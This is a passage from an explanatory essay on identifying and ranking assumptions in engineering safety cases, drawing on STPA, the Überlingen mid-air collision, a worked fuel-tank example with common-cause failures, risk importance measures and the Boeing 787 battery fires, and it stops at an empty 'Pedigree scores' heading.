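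To prevent the distraction during take-off, the designers gave pilots a switch that suppresses resolution advisories but still shows nearby traffic. They assumed that pilots would use it only during take-off or on the final approach to parallel runways, when two aircraft may come close enough that TCAS would call for an evasive manoeuvre. The switch creates a new hazard, because a pilot who forgets to switch back loses much of the protection. Analysts therefore have to repeat the questions for each safeguard they add.

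Leveson applies the same questions to managers, which can reveal assumptions that a study of the hardware would probably miss. After the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, NASA set up an independent authority to approve exceptions to its technical requirements. If approvals took too long, engineers might work around the authority, so its design rested on the assumption that approvals would be quick enough.

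Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, analysts using STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and more, at lower cost. They teach and promote the method, and they support this strong claim mainly with presentations at MIT's own workshops. The ferry example does show a kind of problem that a search for broken parts would miss. But analysts using STPA can miss things too, most obviously by leaving someone off the diagram. If they drew only TCAS and the pilots, they would not see that a ground controller might contradict TCAS.

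### Listing the design's limits

Designers usually know some things their design cannot do. Leveson turns each of these limits into an assumption by working out what people must do, or avoid doing, to keep it from causing harm.

TCAS gives no protection against aircraft without working transponders, so it relies on each country's authorities to keep such aircraft out of the airspace where it operates. It gives no resolution advisory if a pilot turns it on in the middle of a conflict, so pilots must turn it on before take-off. A self-test stops TCAS from working for up to 20 seconds, so pilots must run the test only rarely in flight.

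This search is quick, and many of the assumptions it produces are easy to check by watching pilots. But it can only cover limits that somebody has noticed. The engineers who reused the Ariane 4 guidance software did not think of its range of horizontal velocities as a limit on the new rocket.

### Imagining that the system has already failed

People often treat an event as impossible if they can't think of how it could happen, and they tend to stop looking once they have found one explanation. Leveson describes both habits as biases in judging risk. One remedy, often called a premortem, is to tell people that the accident has already happened and ask them to explain it. Dewar and colleagues also begin their search for hedging actions with an imagined failure, and they recommend writing a plausible fictional world around it.

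For TCAS, someone might ask a group of pilots, controllers and engineers to suppose that two airliners with working TCAS have collided on a clear night. Each person writes an explanation alone, so that the most senior person's theory doesn't become everyone's. Starting from the accident makes it easier to bring up embarrassing possibilities, such as a sleeping controller, and encourages people to combine failures they would otherwise consider one at a time.

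The results depend on who takes part and what they can imagine. Leveson notes that people think of sudden, dramatic events more readily than slow, cumulative ones, so a group may describe an explosion in detail and overlook three years of postponed maintenance. A second round could help if the group has to explain the accident without any equipment breaking or anyone doing anything unusual that day.

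### The Überlingen collision

Two airliners with working TCAS collided on a clear night, on 1 July 2002, near Überlingen in southern Germany. A Russian Tupolev was taking passengers from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 was carrying cargo to Brussels. They were flying on crossing paths at about 36,000 feet, and a control centre in Zurich was responsible for both.

Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller in Zurich told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, they received a TCAS advisory to climb, and the Boeing's crew received one to descend. The Tupolev's crew kept following the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

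The designers of the TCAS procedures had foreseen that a controller might contradict TCAS. At the time they had no practical way to show a controller what TCAS had advised, so they decided that the pilot should always follow TCAS and the co-pilot should tell the controller by radio. Leveson lists three assumptions about controllers, pilots and training that did not hold that night.

The first was that two controllers would be on duty. The rota did have two, but the BFU found that for years managers had known and accepted that one would rest when traffic was light. That night the second controller left about 20 minutes before the collision. The one who stayed had to work at two desks with different radio frequencies, and he was busy with a delayed Airbus. Maintenance had also put the direct telephone lines out of use. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their screens and tried eleven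 times to phone Zurich, but could not get through.

The second assumption was that pilots would follow TCAS if a controller contradicted it. Leveson writes that nobody had checked this, so nobody knew whether pilots had failed to follow TCAS in such cases before. The Tupolev's co-pilot questioned the descent twice, but the others did not act on his questions. According to their airline, the pilots had never faced a TCAS event in service.

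The third was that airlines were training pilots to follow TCAS in such a conflict. Leveson says that this airline had not done so for a long time and that apparently nobody was checking. According to the BFU, however, everyone in the Tupolev's flight crew except the flight engineer had completed a TCAS course and passed a test, though they had not practised in a simulator. One part of their manual prohibited any manoeuvre against a TCAS advisory, but another described keeping a lookout and following the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision. An inspector who checked only whether the crew had finished the course would have missed these problems.

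Other airlines had the same weakness. After the accident, the journalist David Learmount contacted several, and none had regular simulator training in which a controller's urgent order contradicted TCAS. The BFU also found that the international rules for TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory.

The arrangement depended on more than these three assumptions. The Boeing's co-pilot had gone to the lavatory just before the first warning, so the captain was alone at the controls when the resolution advisory came. The crew reported their descent 23 seconds after the advisory, as soon as the radio channel was free, and the controller did not hear them. Leveson writes that maintenance had disabled the controller's audible collision warning. According to the BFU, the visual warning was missing instead, and nobody had made sure the controller knew. The audible warning sounded 32 seconds before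 the collision, but nobody in the control room noticed it.

The designers already knew that their solution depended on what pilots did, and Zurich's managers already knew about the empty desk, so a better search for assumptions would probably not have prevented this accident. They needed a record that made someone responsible for checking both.

### Assumptions in a safety-case diagram

Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram, where they can write each assumption next to the claim that needs it. In Goal Structuring Notation, the drawing method that SCSC publishes, lines run from each boxed claim down to the narrower claims and evidence that support it. Three other elements explain a claim or a step in the argument.

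- An *assumption* could be "pilots follow a resolution advisory even if the controller contradicts it".
- *Context* sets out the circumstances in which to read a claim, such as "aircraft with TCAS II in controlled airspace".
- A *justification* gives the reason for a choice, such as "pilots follow TCAS because the controller cannot see the advisory".

An assumption can easily end up under another label, as the examples show. The justification depends on controllers being unable to see advisories, which would change if someone installed an automatic link. The context depends on the aircraft staying in controlled airspace. Reviewers who look only for elements labelled "assumption" would miss both.

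The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, part of its guidance for project teams, says each assumption should be a single, unambiguous statement. In the Überlingen case, for example, "Crews are trained to follow TCAS and do so" combines two assumptions that need separate checks, because crews can be trained to follow TCAS and still not do so.

Some software can read these diagrams as data. SCSC's *GSN and SACM* explains how to translate them into a standard data format for safety cases, in which an assumption is a claim marked "assumed". A program could therefore list every assumption in a large safety case. If someone later finds evidence for an assumption, the engineers can change its mark and attach the evidence without rebuilding the argument.

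Claims-Arguments-Evidence is another way to draw a safety case. It gives more attention to the steps between claims, and each step can carry a *side-warrant*, a statement of why the lower claims or evidence are enough to establish the claim above. For example, an engineer might infer from "pilots in a simulator responded within five seconds" that "airline pilots will respond within five seconds". The side-warrant would be that pilots in flight respond as quickly as pilots in the simulator. A side-warrant that has no evidence of its own is an assumption.

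Unlike a separate list of assumptions, required side-warrants make authors ask why each step works. They also give reviewers a place to attach a defeater, which is a specific reason to doubt the step. An author in a hurry can still write something bland, such as "the simulator is representative".

### The assumption register

A diagram shows where an assumption fits in the argument, but it usually doesn't show who will check it later. For that, engineers need an assumption register, a list they keep up to date for as long as the system is in use. Leveson asks for four entries for each warning sign that people monitor: the assumption behind it, how to check it, when to check it, and what to do if the assumption is false.

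She also wants someone to be responsible for making the check and following up any problem, so it makes sense to add an owner as a fifth entry. For some assumptions, the owner may need to come from outside the project. For example, a manager who saves money by letting one controller rest is a poor choice to check that two are working.

Here are two rows that a register for TCAS might have contained before 2002.

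| Assumption | Owner | How to check it | When to check it | What to do if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two controllers are at work in the Zurich control room at all times | An inspector at the Swiss aviation regulator | Compare the rota with records of who was at each desk, and visit at night without notice | Every month, and before any maintenance on the control room's equipment | Call the second controller back and limit traffic until both are at their desks |
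| Pilots follow a resolution advisory even if the controller contradicts it | The airline's head of safety | Give crews a conflicting order in a simulator, and review flight data after every real advisory | At each crew's yearly training, and after any change to the manual | Retrain the crew before its next flight, correct the manual and warn the regulator |

People are most tempted to be vague in the last column. Leveson wants them to agree on the action before anything goes wrong, because people under pressure find reasons to dismiss bad news. "Review the situation" would be a poor entry, because a review may not lead to action in time. TEPCO had reviewed its alarming tsunami estimate and was still considering it when the tsunami flooded its plant.

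A register should also show which parts of the design depend on each assumption. In Leveson's specification for TCAS, cross-references connect the hazards to the safety requirements and the design features meant to satisfy them. If airliners became faster, engineers could follow these references to the decisions that depended on the 600-knot limit. Without them, the engineers would have to search the whole design to find out what to change.

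### How long should the list be?

Dewar and colleagues set no firm limit on the number of assumptions, but they say "2,000 is clearly too many". They would rather keep a doubtful assumption at first than drop it too early. If the list has to be shortened, they want the organisation's leaders to make or approve the cuts, because the analysts may not know which risks the leaders are willing to accept.

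A list can be long without creating much daily work. An early version of Leveson's method produced a list of 250 possible risks in the plan for NASA's new safety authority, but people could deal with most of them through shaping and hedging actions, without continual monitoring. Before the *Columbia* accident, she points out, the shuttle programme was already collecting 600 measurements a month, none of which helped to predict it. People can also save work by checking a process instead of its individual results. For example, an airline with a reliable pilot training system can check the system regularly and test only a sample of pilots.

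A trial at a drinking-water treatment plant suggests that people may use only part of a list. Ioannis Dokas and colleagues, whose work Leveson describes, extended STPA to look for early signs of trouble. They found 43 warning signs, of which the plant's staff were already using six. Managers and staff thought 14 of the 43 important enough to include in the plant's safety system. The trial found signs that the staff had not been monitoring, but it doesn't show whether the plant became safer or whether the 29 signs they left out were harmless.

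Dewar and colleagues expect an organisation's list of assumptions to grow each time it repeats the exercise, and they accept that nobody can know when the list is complete. There is no master list to compare it with, and the people searching share many of the beliefs they are trying to find.

Two teams can estimate roughly how many assumptions they have missed by searching separately and comparing their lists, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose the first team finds 20 assumptions, the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's assumptions. If it has also found half of all the assumptions, the total is 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five are missing. The true number missing is probably higher, because engineers with similar training tend to overlook the same things. A team that includes pilots,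 maintenance staff or people from another industry would make the comparison more useful.

Accidents and near misses reveal some of the remaining assumptions. When one happens without warning, Leveson wants people to add the relevant assumption to the list and find out why it was missing. If the reason is that nobody had asked the night shift how they really worked, the night shift may know about several other missing assumptions.

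## Which assumptions carry the load?

Engineers usually find more assumptions than they can watch closely. To pick out the load-bearing ones, they can apply the negation test, which means supposing each assumption false in turn and checking whether the argument still holds. Dewar and colleagues use the test on plans, where the answer is a matter of judgement. Many safety cases contain a calculation, which engineers can also use to work out how wrong an assumption would have to be before the claim failed.

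### Choosing what to suppose

Most assumptions can be false in more than one way. Suppose engineers assume that a fuel tank will come close to overflowing once in ten years. If the true figure is once in nine years, their argument will probably still hold, but if it is once a week, it probably won't. A sensible value to test is the worst one that someone could defend as plausible. Whether a numerical assumption is load-bearing therefore depends partly on how vulnerable it is.

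Which assumptions carry the load also depends on how the engineers word the claim. An error that doubles the expected number of accidents would disprove "at most one accident in 100,000 years" but not "at most five".

Some assumptions affect the decision without affecting the claim. For example, a company might decide against fitting an extra shut-off valve to a tank because it assumes the valve would cost €50,000. If the real price is €500, the tank is still as safe as the engineers claimed, but the company might well decide to fit the valve.

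### Chains and backups

Suppose the tank has a single automatic shut-off. To prevent an overflow, the sensor must detect the high level, the controller must send a signal, the valve must close, and the fuel must have no other way in. If any of these conditions is not met, the tank can overflow, so each is a load-bearing assumption.

An argument like this gets weaker with each added premise. If it has ten independent premises, each 99 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 90 per cent. If the premises are not independent, the chance is still between 90 and 99 per cent, so wrongly assuming independence makes little difference.

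With a second shut-off, the tank is safe if either one works, so the argument depends much less on the first. It depends instead on the assumption that the two will not fail together. In the lecture slides *Common Cause Failures*, Rausand explains that engineers can multiply the two failure probabilities only if the failures are independent, meaning that knowing one has happened does not change the probability of the other. If each shut-off fails on 1 occasion in 100, multiplying gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that both fail. But if every fault disables both, the true chance is 1 in 100. NASA made this kind of mistake when it counted *Challenger*'s second O-ring as a backup.

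Independence is also easy to leave off the list of assumptions, because an engineer can assume it without stating it, by multiplying two probabilities.

### A tank with two shut-offs

The figures in this example are invented. A fuel tank has 0.1 overfill demands a year, so about once in ten years pumping continues when the tank is full and a shut-off has to stop it. The tank has two shut-off channels, each with its own sensor, controller and valve, and either can stop the flow alone. Each channel fails on 1 demand in 100. The regulator will tolerate 5 overflows in 100,000 years.

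If the channels fail independently, the expected rate is:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 overflows a year

That is one overflow per tank every 100,000 years, or one a century among 1,000 such tanks. The design passes comfortably. The engineers can now change one assumption at a time.

| What they change | Overflows in 100,000 years | Within the limit of 5? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | Yes |
| Demands double to 0.2 a year | 2 | Yes |
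| One channel fails on 2 demands in 100 | 2 | Yes |
| 10% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both | About 11 | No |

Of these three changes, only the loss of independence makes the design fail. It does so once shared causes account for more than about 4 per cent of failures, whereas either the demand rate or one channel's probability of failure would have to rise more than fivefold.

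### The beta-factor model

The last row of the table comes from the beta-factor model, which according to Rausand is the most common way to calculate the effect of common-cause failures. These are failures in which one event disables several safeguards. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of a component's failures that have a shared cause:

β = rate of common-cause failures ÷ rate of all failures

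If each channel fails on a demand with probability *q*, the probability that both fail is roughly:

β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)²

The first term is the chance that a shared cause makes both channels fail, and the second is the chance that they both fail separately. For the tank, *q* is 0.01 and β is 0.1, so the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.000081. Multiplying their sum by 0.1 demands a year gives about 11 overflows in 100,000 years. Shared causes produce more than nine-tenths of these overflows, even though they account for only one-tenth of each channel's failures.

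For several components to fail from a shared cause, something must go wrong and there must be a reason it affects more than one of them. For example, a technician might misread the instructions for calibrating a level sensor, and if the same technician calibrates a second sensor, both will be wrong. The reason is often something the components share, such as software, procedures or location. The failures need not happen at the same moment. In one of Rausand's examples, damp air in a room gradually ruins several gas detectors, perhaps with a long time between the first failure and the last. The room is still left unprotected if nobody repairs the first detector before the others fail.

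Under IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, engineers can estimate β by answering about 40 yes-or-no questions on topics such as physical separation and staff training. For sensors and valves, the result is between 1 and 10 per cent, so 10 per cent is the highest value this method gives. The tank passes if β is 1 per cent, with about 2 overflows in 100,000 years, but fails if β is 10 per cent.

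Field data suggest higher values. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance records from six Norwegian oil and gas installations. It suggested a β of 12 per cent for shutdown valves and 15 per cent for the sensors that measure level, pressure, temperature and flow. An industry handbook had given 5 per cent for the valves and 6 per cent for the sensors. The tank would fail with any of these four values.

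These are averages, and the installations differed a lot. Some had no common-cause failures in certain types of equipment, while others had a very high share. Hauge and colleagues also counted valves that failed together in different parts of a plant, which may not be a good guide to a pair on one tank. They recommend adjusting the average for each site with a checklist. Even so, their data make it hard to defend a safety case that assumes β is zero.

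The model also simplifies by letting a shared cause disable only one component or all of them, so it can't represent an event that disables two channels out of three. It also holds the total failure rate fixed, so if engineers eliminate a shared fault, β goes down but the formula counts the eliminated failures as independent ones. This miscount hardly matters for the tank, because two independent failures rarely coincide.

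### Testing assumptions together

Testing one assumption at a time can make a design look sturdier than it is. The tank survives each of the small changes below on its own, but only some of the combinations.

| What the engineers change | Overflows in 100,000 years | Within the limit of 5? |
|---|---|---|
| Demands double and one channel's failure probability doubles | 4 | Yes |
| Both channels' failure probabilities double | 4 | Yes |
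| Demands double and both channels' failure probabilities double | 8 | No |
| 2% of failures have a shared cause | About 3 | Yes |
| 2% of failures have a shared cause and demands double | About 6 | No |

So the demand rate can be load-bearing in combination with another assumption, even though it looked harmless when the engineers tested it alone. Whether a modest error in one assumption is harmless depends on how much of the safety margin the other errors have used up.

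A list of 20 assumptions contains 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so nobody can test every combination by hand. It helps to look for assumptions that a single event could make false together. If the depot became busier, for example, staff would fill the tank more often and demands might double. Staff might also have less time for maintenance, and testing both channels half as often would roughly double each channel's probability of failure. A single business decision could therefore lead to the case in the third row of the table.

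Several entries on the list may also depend on the same belief. If the engineers took the figure of 1 in 100 from a handbook and used it for both channels, an error in the handbook makes both figures wrong. Tripling one channel's figure gives 3 overflows in 100,000 years, which is acceptable, but tripling both gives 9.

### Importance measures

A nuclear plant has far more components than the tank, so engineers use software to rank them. The software runs a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of which combinations of failures could cause an accident and how likely each combination is. A *minimal cut set* is a combination that would no longer cause the accident if any one of its failures were removed. If the engineers ignore shared causes of failure, the tank has one minimal cut set, the failure of both channels.

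In *Importance of Basic Events*, Haugen and Rausand define several measures of how much an event contributes to the risk. In the table below, *Q* is the probability of an overflow on a given demand, which is 0.0001 if the channels are independent.

| Measure | Formula for channel A | What it means | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum importance | *Q* if A fails − *Q* if A works | How much difference A's failure makes to the probability of an accident | 0.01 − 0 = 0.01 |
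| Fussell-Vesely importance | Probability of the minimal cut sets that include A's failure ÷ *Q* (approximately) | The share of accidents in which A's failure plays a part | 0.0001 ÷ 0.0001 = 1 |
| Risk achievement worth | *Q* if A fails ÷ *Q* | How many times likelier an accident becomes if A is certain to fail | 0.01 ÷ 0.0001 = 100 |

Risk achievement worth is close to a numerical negation test, though a harsh one, because it assumes that the channel never works. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, defined it as a way to find the features that matter most for keeping the risk at its present level. The report paired it with risk reduction worth, which shows where improvements would help most.

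Birnbaum importance does not depend on how likely the event itself is. This is useful for sorting assumptions, because it separates how much the safety case depends on an assumption from how likely the assumption is to be false. Fussell-Vesely importance combines the two. Haugen and Rausand suggest that Birnbaum importance's independence from the event's likelihood may be a weakness, but they also describe how analysts can use the measure to direct data collection. Analysts can start with rough estimates, calculate the importance of each event, and then spend most of their time finding better data for the events that score highest.

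### What the measures miss

The table does not show that the tank's safety depends on the two channels being independent. The software can rank only events that are in the model, and this model contains no event that disables both channels.

If the engineers add a shared cause to the model, with β at 10 per cent, it ranks first. It has a risk achievement worth of about 925 and contributes to 93 per cent of overflows. Channel A's own faults have a risk achievement worth of about 9 and contribute to 7 per cent. Eliminating all of A's own faults would only reduce the rate from about 11 overflows in 100,000 years to 10, while eliminating the shared cause would bring it below 1. But the engineers can get these results from the software only after they have questioned the assumption of independence.

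Other assumptions are also part of the model's structure. The tank model assumes that fuel enters only through the two valves. If staff sometimes fill the tank through a hose at the top, it can overflow even when both channels work. To test this assumption, the engineers have to add the hose to the model and recalculate the rate. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the US nuclear regulator, treats assumptions about the model's logic separately from those that affect one event or several, and has a further category for combinations.

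The regulator's own safety advisers had raised similar concerns much earlier, when the regulator was considering using importance measures to decide which nuclear plant components needed special treatment. In *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards pointed out that analysts usually calculate importance for one component at a time, although a decision may affect a whole group. Relaxing maintenance on a group of valves could matter a lot even if each valve matters little by itself. The committee also warned that gaps in the model, such as incomplete coverage of fires, human performance or shutdown periods, distort the rankings.

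It also objected to the cut-off values. In some applications, a component counted as highly significant if its Fussell-Vesely importance was above 0.005 and its risk achievement worth was above 2, but other applications used different numbers. Nobody knew how these choices related to the risk of reactor core damage. With cut-offs of 0.005 and 2, channel A's own faults and the shared cause would both count as highly significant, even though eliminating A's own faults would leave the tank over the limit.

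The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards preferred calculating how each option would change the overall risk, and accepted importance measures where that was difficult. The same preference makes sense for assumptions. Engineers should use the importance rankings to decide which assumptions to examine first, and rerun the whole calculation with an assumption negated where they can.

### From risk to decisions

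A high score does not always mean that an event could change the decision. If channel A never worked, the tank would overflow 100 times in 100,000 years, far above the limit. But if another design had an expected rate of 1 overflow in 100 million years, the complete failure of a component with the same risk achievement worth of 100 would raise the rate to only 1 in a million years. *Deciding with Thresholds* (Borgonovo and Cillo, 2017) makes this criticism of importance measures in general. It proposes a measure that combines the present risk, the importance of the event and the acceptable limit, and shows how to apply it to groups of events as well as single ones. *On the Relationship between Safety and Decision Significance* (Borgonovo, Cillo and Smith, 2018) argues that the difference between raising the risk and changing the decision matters particularly while a system is still being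 designed, when the failure of one component might turn "accept" into "reject".

Engineers can also express the load in money, by working out what it is worth to know whether an assumption is true. Suppose, again with invented figures, that replacing one of the tank's channels with a different make would solve the problem of shared causes, and would cost €20,000 during construction or €100,000 afterwards. The engineers think there is a 30 per cent chance that the shared fraction is too high. If it is, an inspector will eventually find out and order the change. Leaving aside the cost of an overflow in the meantime, waiting has an expected cost of €30,000, so they should replace the channel now for €20,000. If they could find out the true fraction first, there would be only a 30 per cent chance of having to spend the €20,000, for an expected cost of €6,000. The information is therefore worth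 up to €14,000.

In *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025) favour this kind of measure because it gives an absolute value as well as a ranking. A value of zero is informative too. If the engineers are confident in their other figures and sure that demands could at most double, a better estimate of the demand rate has zero value, because they would build the same tank whatever they learned.

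## Which assumptions are most likely to be violated, and which should be tested first?

A safety case can depend heavily on an assumption that is safe to rely on. For example, a boiler needs oxygen in the air to burn cleanly, but nobody needs to test whether the oxygen is there. To decide what to test, engineers also have to judge how likely each load-bearing assumption is to fail and whether a test would detect the failure.

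### Matching changes to assumptions

Engineers start by fixing a time horizon, such as the 20 years a company plans to use a fuel tank. They list changes that could plausibly happen in that time and have some bearing on the plan, which Dewar and colleagues call "elements of change". They then match each change to the assumptions it would break. People often misjudge which changes are plausible because they underestimate how quickly things can change. They can also misjudge which changes will affect them. Swiss watchmakers, for example, produced the first digital watch but dismissed it as having little relevance to their trade.

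For the tank with two shut-off channels, the list might begin like this.

| Plausible change within 20 years | Assumptions it could break |
|---|---|
| The depot gets busier | Overfill demands stay at 0.1 a year; each channel fails on only 1 demand in 100 |
| One technician takes over the calibration of both sensors | The channels fail independently |
| The depot switches to a fuel that damages valve seals | Each channel fails on only 1 demand in 100; the channels fail independently |
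| Staff start topping up the tank through a hose | Fuel enters only through the two valves |
| New field data show that this type of valve fails more often than the handbook says | Each channel fails on only 1 demand in 100 |

In the last row nothing about the tank changes, because the assumption was false all along.

To find changes in the world that could affect the Army, RAND used the Delphi method, which collects experts' opinions without letting one person dominate. The organisers asked 16 people at RAND, almost half of them serving officers, to imagine that they had been asleep for 30 years and had to work out what the Army was now for. Participants could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world, which showed what changes they thought possible. For example, one participant asked whether there had been breakthroughs in weapons technology, and the organisers matched this question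 to the assumption that America's long-range weapons would be effective. They matched questions to assumptions through discussion and admitted that they had no systematic procedure.

Finding an organisation's assumptions takes detailed knowledge of the organisation, but Dewar and colleagues think it is almost better to have outsiders suggest what might change.

They also recommend recording each way an assumption could fail, however unlikely it seems. The Army once assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. That assumption could have failed because an enemy overran Europe, the Europeans asked the Americans to leave, or American voters demanded a withdrawal. It actually failed because the Soviet threat disappeared, which planners would not have picked as the most plausible cause.

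### Kinds of assumption that often fail

Assumptions about people are obvious ones to check, because people change how they work. Leveson writes that waivers of technical requirements had become routine before the loss of the shuttle *Columbia*. Assumptions about maintenance and the operating environment are often vulnerable too, because equipment wears out in ways the designers did not allow for and the environment changes.

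She pays particular attention to independence. The blowout preventer on the Macondo oil well was supposed to seal the well in an emergency. It had redundant units, but they shared a way of failing. In 2010 the well blew out and destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Many people in the industry believed that blowout preventers never failed, although ineffective ones had already contributed to several serious accidents.

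Leveson's evidence consists of accidents, so it cannot show how often each kind of assumption fails. The evidence that independence assumptions fail is somewhat stronger, because Hauge and colleagues also found shared causes of failure in routine maintenance records. Leveson's examples are a good reason to examine the other kinds closely, but they are a poor basis for ranking them.

### Leveson's case against likelihood

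Leveson argues that nobody has a sound basis for estimating how likely most of these violations are. Different groups calculating the risk of the same system have sometimes reached very different figures. Analysts often leave out operator error, bad decisions and software because their probabilities are difficult, perhaps impossible, to estimate. Many of the errors are also not random. The guidance software on Ariane 5 had a fault that would have stopped the software on every flight along the same path, so a failure rate would have been the wrong way to describe the fault.

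Leveson also objects to the timing of these estimates. Early in a project, analysts commonly judge the likelihood of each hazard before they have studied what could cause it, and they may then drop the ones that seem unlikely. She says she has helped investigate many accidents caused by hazards that analysts had dismissed in this way.

She cites as evidence a 1993 report by Robert Follensbee on five accidents and one near-accident involving large airliners, where the calculated probabilities were one in a billion or less. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because airliners fly millions of hours a year and have many parts that can fail, so some very improbable failures will happen even if all the calculations are right.

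Leveson would ask only whether an assumption could fail during the system's lifetime. If it could, it deserves serious attention, though not necessarily an expensive safeguard. She accepts that this uses plausibility as a stand-in for likelihood, but thinks people make fewer mistakes choosing between "possible" and "impossible" than choosing a number or a vague word such as "remote". She does let engineers treat some possible events, such as a meteorite hitting an aircraft, as impossible for practical purposes. That exception seems to require some idea of how likely the event is.

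### The Boeing 787 battery

Her most striking example is the lithium-ion battery of the Boeing 787. On 7 January 2013, a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later, another battery failed on an All Nippon Airways flight, and the pilots made an emergency landing at Takamatsu in Japan. In both cases, battery cells had overheated and vented their contents.

According to NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), Boeing had estimated that a cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours. Two such events occurred before the fleet had flown 52,000 hours, nearly 400 times the roughly 0.005 expected at Boeing's rate. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two or more would have been about 1 in 70,000.

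A third battery failed in January 2014, after Boeing had modified the design. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2014) counted three events in under 250,000 hours, still about 120 times the rate Boeing had estimated. It found that Boeing had based this estimate on the failure records of similar lithium-ion batteries, and that the estimate was "probably inappropriate".

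A more basic assumption was also wrong. Boeing's analysis identified overcharging as the only known fault that could make a battery vent with fire. Boeing knew that a short circuit inside a cell could make that cell vent, but did not consider that the heat might spread from cell to cell. During development, engineers forced a nail into a cell to create a short circuit, and the battery did not go into thermal runaway, an uncontrolled rise in temperature. But they had left out the wire that grounds the battery box on the aircraft. After the Takamatsu incident, investigators ran the test with and without the wire, and the battery went into thermal runaway only when the wire was connected.

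There had been other warnings. A development battery caught fire during charging in 2006, probably after an internal short circuit. In 2009 another battery vented during a test, and Boeing and its suppliers concluded that a short circuit in one cell was the most likely cause.

The 787 supports Leveson's distrust of numbers for new technology, but her question may not have prevented the fires. Boeing already treated internal short circuits as possible. To prevent the fires, it would have had to ask separately whether the heat could spread, and then repeat the nail test with the wire attached. The numerical estimate did have one advantage over a verdict of "possible", since two events in 52,000 hours could prove the estimate wrong.

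### The reply from probabilists

Supporters of using probabilities point out that no company can test everything at once. A company with 200 vulnerable assumptions and three inspectors has to choose where the inspectors go first. Without a stated ranking, inspectors may go wherever the last accident happened or wherever a manager is worried, and nobody can check the reasoning.

Paté-Cornell (2025), a risk analyst at Stanford University, argues in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that verbal descriptions of risk make rational comparison impossible and often mix facts with the feelings of experts and decision makers. Such descriptions also tend to miss dependence between failures, as when one flood disables several safeguards. If an organisation decides to ignore a rare but grave event, she wants it to do so explicitly.

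Her answer to the lack of statistics is Bayesian probability, which expresses how strongly the available evidence supports a belief. Analysts can use it for an event that has never happened, combining evidence from tests, engineering models, expert judgement and records of similar equipment. For example, the designers of the first nuclear power plants could learn from the reactors in US Navy submarines.

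Boeing also used records from similar equipment, so this approach can go badly wrong. Paté-Cornell says that test data are worth more the more closely the test matches the real part and its surroundings. The nail test without the ground wire did not match them closely enough. But her method works only if analysts notice such differences. As *Assumptions in quantitative risk assessments* points out, a probability judgement can itself rest on unstated assumptions, for example about how the system works.

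The two sides partly agree. Leveson accepts that people can judge even likelihood better once they understand how a failure could happen. Dewar and colleagues also prefer plausibility, but they say that planners who have to shorten the list of vulnerable assumptions should remove those with the lowest product of importance and probability. They give this advice reluctantly, because planners who followed it might have dismissed the end of the Soviet threat in Europe. A sensible compromise is to use Leveson's question to decide what stays on the list and rough probabilities to decide what to test first.

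### Assumption deviation risk

Risk researcher Terje Aven has proposed keeping probabilities but stating how well founded they are. In 2013 he introduced *assumption deviation risk*, the risk that reality differs from an assumption in a way that matters. Analysts consider deviations of different sizes and judge how likely each one is, how it would affect the consequences, and how strong the knowledge behind these judgements is.

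Suppose the tank's engineers assume that 1 per cent of each channel's failures have a shared cause. If the true share is 5 per cent, they should expect about 6 overflows in 100,000 years, and if it is 10 per cent, about 11. They would also estimate how probable each deviation is, and might rate their knowledge as weak because all their data come from other sites. An ordinary sensitivity analysis would give them the overflow figures but not the probabilities or the rating of their knowledge.

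Bani-Mustafa, Flage and colleagues, in *An extended method for evaluating assumptions deviations in quantitative risk assessment*, turned this into a step-by-step procedure, which they applied to the risk of flooding at a nuclear power plant. Experts estimate how far the true value is from the assumed one:

deviation = (believed true value − assumed value) ÷ assumed value

If the tank's engineers assumed 0.1 demands a year but now believe the true figure is 0.15, the deviation is +50 per cent. They also calculate the margin, which is the deviation at which the decision would change. Demands could rise to 0.5 a year before the tank reached its limit of 5 overflows in 100,000 years, so the margin is +400 per cent.

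To rate the strength of knowledge, the experts give a score from 1 to 3 on each of five questions:

- how realistic the assumptions behind the estimates are
- how well people understand what is going on
- whether reliable data exist
- whether other experts agree
- how competent the people making the judgement are

The analysts combine the overall rating, which is a weighted average, with the other judgements to class each assumption as very critical, not very critical or not critical. A very critical assumption has weak support and could push the risk over the safety limit if it fails, so it needs further study.

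The procedure also covers cautious assumptions. Engineers comparing two designs may choose the more dangerous one if they make very pessimistic assumptions about the safer design and realistic ones about the other.

The method's deviation formula doesn't work if the assumed value is zero, as when engineers assume that the tank's channels share no causes of failure. The lowest of the three likelihood bands runs from 0 to 20 per cent, so an assumption with a one-in-five chance of being wrong gets the same score as one that is almost certainly right. Bani-Mustafa and colleagues also leave out assumptions about the model's structure and any that analysts cannot express as numbers, so their procedure might well not have covered Boeing's belief that heat would not spread between cells.

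### Pedigree scores

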